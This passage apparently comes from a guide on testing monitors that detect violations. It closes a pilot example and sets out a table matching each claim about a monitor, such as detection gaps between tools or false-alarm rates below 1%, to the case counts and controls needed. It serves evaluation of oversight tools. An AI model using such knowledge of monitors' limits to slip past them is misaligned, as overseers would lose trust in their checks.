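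By these standards, the developer of the 30-case pilot could report her two detection rates, disclose that she wrote the violations herself and argue for a larger test. She couldn't yet claim any advantage over the company's current monitor.

### Claims and the evidence they need

The numbers in this table assume independent cases. For related cases, they should be multiplied by the design effect.

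| Claim | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The test works, and the tool can catch violations like these | A few dozen planted violations | Runs with nothing planted; a check that each violation really occurred |
| The tool is far better than a trivial rule | About 30 violations and 30 harmless cases | The rule, run on the same cases; harmless cases that look like violations |
| Tool A catches 10 points more than tool B | About 200 violations if they disagree on 26%, about 300 if their errors are unrelated | Both tools on the same cases; equal false-alarm rates; analysis fixed beforehand |
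| Tool A catches 5 points more than tool B | About 780 violations if they disagree on 25% | The same |
| The false-alarm rate is below 1% | 299 harmless cases with no false alarms, or 473 with one | Realistic harmless cases from someone other than the developer |
| About half of all flags are correct when one case in 1,000 is a violation | About 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms | An estimate of how common violations are in real use |
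| The tool catches a stated share of natural violations | About 100 confirmed natural violations | Blind labeling; a random sample of unflagged cases |
| The result holds for new kinds of case | Many sources, with few cases from each | Independent authors; no source in both the training and test data |
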